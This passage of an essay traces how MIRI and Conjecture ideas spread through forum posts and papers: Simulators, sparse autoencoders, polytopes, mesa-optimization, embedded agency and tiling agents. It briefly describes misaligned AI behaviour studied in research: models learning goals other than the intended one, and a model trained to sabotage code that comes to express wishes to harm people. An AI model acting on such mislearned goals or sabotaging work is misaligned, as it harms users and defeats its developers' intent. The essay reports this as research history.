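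It also set up a technical governance team, which publishes its work. Barnett, who had wondered at the end of his year with Soares whether to move into communications and politics, became one of its researchers. In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. MIRI, which had once chosen to withhold its own research, was now asking governments to impose stricter limits on everyone. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for a halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

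This work can succeed only if officials and voters read it, so secrecy would defeat its purpose. The status of the older technical research is less clear. In late 2023 a MIRI staff member admitted that the institute had not been good at communicating its research, partly because it had been, and still was, "keeping our work secret on purpose". MIRI does not seem to have ended the policy since then, but it now does much less of the research the policy was written for. In late 2026 the policy therefore matters mostly for work that is several years old.

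MIRI does not seem to have released the technical details of the 2017 directions either. Kwa became less worried about sharing his team's ideas after a year without impressive results. The same reasoning would apply to the 2017 program, since a rival is unlikely to benefit soon from ideas that their inventors could not make work. MIRI may disagree, because Soares still had some hope for the theory in 2020 and someone else might be able to fix it. As long as the research stays private, other researchers cannot figure out why it failed, and someone with the same idea may spend years repeating the attempt.

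## Which ideas spread without papers, and which did not

Nobody outside MIRI can build on its 2017 research directions, but other people took up ideas that MIRI and Conjecture did release. Many of these ideas first appeared as forum posts, and sometimes different researchers later wrote the paper.

### Language models as simulators

On 2 September 2022 janus, a pseudonym shared by two people at Conjecture, posted *Simulators*. Most alignment theory at the time was about agents, systems that pursue goals, and GPT-3 did not fit that description well. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of a text. With the right prompt it would write as a smuggler planning a route across a border, but it would just as readily write the mistake that got him caught.

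janus proposed separating the *simulator*, which is the trained model, from the *simulacra*, which are the characters and things in the text it produces. The analogy was with physics. The same laws govern rocks and people with opposite aims, and nobody supposes that the laws want what any of the people want. janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the limits of its own power. To guess what such a system will do, people therefore need to know which character it is playing.

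Others had said parts of this before, and janus quoted some of them. Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers had compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. janus later wrote that the post mostly stated obvious things, but pointed them out to people who had not noticed them and supplied words for them. One reader who had used such models a lot agreed that the post seemed obvious at first, but then found that having the words made it much easier to explain what was wrong with other people's claims about GPT.

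The new words also caused confusion. Some readers took "simulator" to mean that the model runs an internal copy of the world that produced its training text, and objected that it does not. A defender answered that the model simulates only the text, one step at a time, using rules it has learned for how text continues.

Eight months after the post, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds brought the idea to an academic audience in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They credited janus for the simulator framing and illustrated it with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot without hidden notes doesn't pick one and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The researchers suggested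 that a chatbot similarly maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

Shanahan and his co-authors also added a claim that readers could test. If a chatbot says something false because it is making things up, its answer will vary widely when the user regenerates it, but if its training data is out of date, it will keep giving the same wrong answer, for example that France are the football world champions after Argentina has won. They left out janus's speculation about superintelligence. *Nature* published the paper in November 2023.

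Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, but McDonell and Reynolds were at EleutherAI, the collective most of Conjecture's founders had come from. In 2021 the two had already published a paper describing a language model as generating a branching multiverse of possible texts. Because they were already close to the idea, this case does not show that academics find good ideas on forums unaided.

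Once a paper existed, some of the credit moved to it. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) attributes the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan and his colleagues. Academics normally cite the version they read, but a reader who looks no further will not credit janus.

Researchers closer to the forums have kept citing the post. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The paper claims no originality for the basic idea and lists janus among its earlier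 sources, along with Shanahan's paper and another 2022 work, by Andreas. Conjecture had concluded within three months that experienced researchers did not find the post helpful. That may have been true of the people it asked, but the idea lasted longer than that conclusion suggested.

### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's most widely used idea came out in December 2022 as an unfinished report. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried to solve a problem that Anthropic had described that September. A neural network seems to represent more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons, provided only a few features are active at once. As a result, a single neuron responds to many unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret.

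A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes in the first network's activity, turns it into a long list of feature strengths, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. Training minimizes the sum

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

where *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *c* is the list of feature strengths. The first term punishes inaccurate rebuilding. The second adds up the feature strengths, so the autoencoder does better if it explains each piece of activity with only a few features. The number *α* sets how much this matters.

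The three researchers did not know whether an autoencoder would find the real features or just a convenient way to compress the data. They tested this on artificial data made from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered almost all of the true features over a nearly tenfold range of *α*, even when it had room for several times as many features as the data contained.

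They then tried a small language model, and the results looked different enough from the artificial case that they could not tell whether the method had worked. They published anyway, saying they wanted others to start extracting features as early as possible. Conjecture had resolved a month earlier to release rougher work sooner.

Other people did much of the follow-up work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the first people to repeat the artificial-data experiment had to write their own code, which they released. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023), in *Minor sparse coding update*, reported that results from a tiny language model were much closer to those from artificial data. All three had left Conjecture by the time the replication appeared. If the three had held back the first report until it was convincing, it might have come out much later, or Conjecture might have kept it private,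 as it did the code.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in 2023, nine months after the post. They said they were building on the work of Sharkey, who was a co-author and by then at Apollo Research. Other co-authors were affiliated with EleutherAI and MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. They tested the method on language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score how interpretable a feature was, they had a language model describe what activated it and then use that description to predict where else it would be active. The features scored much better than single neurons, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write an "s" next, as in "let's".

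The following year a leading machine learning conference published a peer-reviewed version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). But the three people who posted the idea did not have to write a paper before others could use it.

### Anthropic's parallel work

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published a much larger study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on Anthropic's own website. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons and extracted up to 131,072 features, including ones for Arabic script and for particular kinds of computer code. To test whether the features were specific to one model, they trained a second model from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46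 for the typical neuron.

Anthropic would probably have arrived at sparse autoencoders without Conjecture. When its researchers described the problem of models mixing features in 2022, they suggested searching for a large set of sparse features as one possible solution. They also tried training models that would not mix features, but found that a neuron could still respond to several unrelated things. Older research had applied similar methods to simpler networks and word representations, and a separate group showed in 2022 that autoencoders can recover true features under certain conditions.

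The two efforts were connected, however. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's study, commented on a draft of Conjecture's post and repeated its experiment. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. This is unusually good evidence of who deserves credit, because Bricken and his colleagues could have presented the method as entirely their own.

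The post therefore probably helped mainly by saving time and letting people outside Anthropic take part. Without it, Cunningham and his colleagues might have started only after Anthropic published. Any estimate of how many months that would have delayed the field is a guess.

Interpretability researchers still cite the forum post directly in academic papers. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists it in its references as an Alignment Forum article, next to the paper by Cunningham and his colleagues.

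Wide use does not prove that a method works as hoped. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) also cites the post, but reports that common measures of autoencoder quality come out broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score on those measures cannot by itself show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. Still, Marks and colleagues, at another company, used evidence from autoencoders to support their account of AI characters. For instance, strengthening features that respond to sarcastic people in ordinary text makes the Assistant sarcastic. Their argument combined two ideas that Conjecture had released within four months of each other.

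### Polytopes

Conjecture did put one of its main ideas into a conventional paper. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) appeared on arXiv in November 2022, after the work had been posted on the forums. Its 11 authors included all three of the company's founders.

They started from a weakness in the usual view that each feature is a direction in the space of a network's activity. When they scaled up the activity that a photograph of a cougar produced in an image classifier, without changing its direction, the classifier began labeling the photograph a cheetah. If features were only directions, scaling should have changed only how intensely the feature was present.

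In many networks, each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The threshold divides the space of possible inputs in two, as a straight line divides a sheet of paper. Thousands of neurons together divide it into a vast number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within a region, exactly the same neurons are active, so the whole network reduces to a single simple formula. Scaling the activity can push it into a region with a different formula, which is how the network's answer can change from cougar to cheetah. Black and his colleagues proposed using these regions, or groups of neighboring ones, as the basic units for understanding a network. They reported that regions could have a single meaning even where a direction had several.

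The mathematics was not new, and the paper acknowledges the earlier theory it drew on. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) had already proved that such regions are polytopes and used them to explain a network's decisions. Conjecture added the connection between these regions and the problem of neurons that have several meanings.

Some outsiders noticed the polytope work. *Neural Polytopes* (2023), a study of the geometry of networks, mentions it in one sentence before turning to a different subject. But polytopes seem to have influenced interpretability far less than sparse autoencoders, which describe features as directions. Black and his colleagues had hoped to improve on that view. Sharkey worked on both, and was posting about autoencoders a month after the polytope paper appeared.

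Polytopes were held back because they were hard to use, clearly not because of the paper format. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Conjecture (2022) admitted it had no clear way to turn the framework into better interpretations. By contrast, an outside researcher could train an autoencoder on a small model and look at the results within weeks.

### MIRI's public ideas

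MIRI was already withholding most of its work when it helped produce one of its most influential papers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) examined cases where a trained model is itself searching for ways to reach a goal. The paper called this *mesa-optimization* and considered when training would produce such a model, and whether its goal would match the one its developers were training for. For example, a model trained to solve mazes whose exit is always behind a green door might learn the goal of reaching green doors. In a new maze with the exit elsewhere, it would search skillfully for a green door instead of the exit.

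MIRI had already described the underlying worry in its 2018 announcement. It compared AI training to evolution, which selected people for having offspring but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defined the terms and worked through the conditions under which the problem would arise. Garrabrant was one of its five authors, and Hubinger had joined MIRI's staff by the end of 2019.

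*Risks from Learned Optimization* was released both as a paper on arXiv and as a series of forum posts, one for each section. Forum readers could discuss it piece by piece, and academics had a single document to cite. Writing it took some time. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the creation of the paper's source files to 12 February 2019, nearly four months before release, and the acknowledgments list 14 people thanked for comments. Turning the paper into posts must have taken little work by comparison, since the text was the same.

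MIRI said that producing the paper had significantly clarified its own thinking, and that it was extremely happy with the research others had done in response. It also said the work had informed *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant considered of comparable importance. This fits poorly with the idea that writing for outsiders mainly takes time away from research.

Garrabrant and Demski published *Embedded Agency* as illustrated posts in late 2018 and put a text version on arXiv the following February. Their starting point was that most theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and larger than it. A real AI is part of the world and smaller than it, and may have to reason about itself or about changes to its own parts. MIRI recorded a large update to the posts in 2020, with several new subsections. Authors can revise preprints too, but a web post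 is easier to keep expanding.

In 2020 Garrabrant followed this with Cartesian frames. A frame is like a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. For example, the rows might be taking an umbrella or leaving it, and the columns rain or sunshine. The same world can be divided in many ways. One table might treat a company as the agent, and another might treat a single employee as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. The mathematics describes how such tables relate. In 2021 he published a paper on the subject with two new co-authors, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild.

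A standard learner weighs complete hypotheses and does well if one of them is true. In infra-Bayesianism, also from 2020, Kosoy and Appel allow partial hypotheses, such as one that sets every second digit in a sequence to zero and leaves the others open. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. They presented this in forum posts, although in the same year they published a revised version of another theory in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Since they could write for journals, they probably chose posts for the newer work for reasons of speed or audience.

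Some of MIRI's vocabulary reached Conjecture. In *Simulators*, janus mentioned embedded agency, inner alignment and tiling agents among the concepts they used when thinking about GPT. Soares had promised to write up the solution to the tiling agents problem.

### The tiling agents result

MIRI wanted AI agents that could "tile", meaning that each could approve another like itself. This is difficult for an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same mathematical system, the AI has to prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, shows that this is impossible in general if the system is consistent. The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then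 each generation could prove less than the one before.

In 2018, Soares promised a paper presenting his solution to the original version of this problem. According to MIRI, he had come across the solution while working mainly on new lines of research, so writing it up may have meant revealing some of the ideas behind the secret program, though he did not give this as a reason for the delay.

The result was still unpublished in late 2019. MIRI did not include it in the work it highlighted in its review of 2020, which covers posts as well as papers. It is unclear whether Soares released it in some form after that. Other researchers therefore had no solution to read for at least two years.

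His brief mention may have helped a little, because people try harder at a problem they believe has an answer. But others could not tell whether his method applied to harder versions, and they could credit him only with claiming a solution. Anyone who solved the problem in the meantime would not have known whether their solution was the same as his.

### What outsiders learned of the 2017 directions

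MIRI named Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein as the sources of the main ideas in its secret program, and said Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. It also said that people who were not excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably would not be excited by the new research either. In 2018 no one at MIRI expected the program "to die soon".

This told outsiders what kind of research MIRI was doing, but not how to do it. They knew that MIRI wanted a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, but they could have come to want that on their own. Conjecture's later plan for cognitive emulation also aimed for systems whose reasoning people could follow, but nothing public connects the two efforts. If somebody has independently rediscovered one of MIRI's secret ideas, only people who knew the original could recognize it.

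### How long the papers took, and who wrote them

| Idea | First public form | Paper | Who wrote the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | Posts, late 2018 | February 2019 | The same two people |
| Tiling agents solution | A brief mention, November 2018 | None among MIRI's highlights for 2019 or 2020 | — |
| Mesa-optimization | Posts and paper together, June 2019 | June 2019 | The same team |
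| Cartesian frames | Posts, 2020 | 2021 | Garrabrant and two new co-authors |
| Polytopes | Post, 2022 | November 2022 | The Conjecture team |
| Simulators | Post, September 2022 | May 2023 | Shanahan and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoders | Post, December 2022 | September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey |

When a post gave others enough to work with, somebody produced a paper within about a year. But none of the posts saved anyone the work of writing. janus spent months on *Simulators*, and Shanahan and his colleagues then did their own writing. Cunningham's team also had to run most of the experiments that made autoencoders convincing.

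The table is also a biased sample, because people remember the posts that caught on. Conjecture published many others, and any good idea that nobody noticed would be missing from the table. A paper might have brought some of them to different readers, or it might have gone unread too. The successful ideas were also circulating among people who already knew one another. Hubinger and Sharkey, for example, both commented on drafts of *Simulators*. A newcomer without those contacts might have waited much longer for a response to the same post.

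### Losses that can be shown

Some drawbacks of informal publication are well documented but small. People who wanted to use Conjecture's autoencoder experiment had to rewrite its code. At least one paper has credited the simulator framing to Shanahan's paper alone. Neither problem stopped the ideas from spreading, and Conjecture could have avoided the first by releasing the code with the post.

In the tiling agents case, not writing anything caused a larger loss. Soares believed he had solved a problem on MIRI's public agenda, but outsiders could not check or extend his solution for at least two years. It is unclear how much this mattered, since the solution may have been wrong or of little use.

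It is uncertain whether withholding the work on the 2017 directions lost the field anything. Years of work by capable people probably produced some useful lesson, if only about which approaches fail. But MIRI's leaders gave up on the program as their main effort, and publication might have led other researchers to waste time on it. The same uncertainty applies to whatever Conjecture kept at its secret and private levels, where outsiders do not know the subjects.
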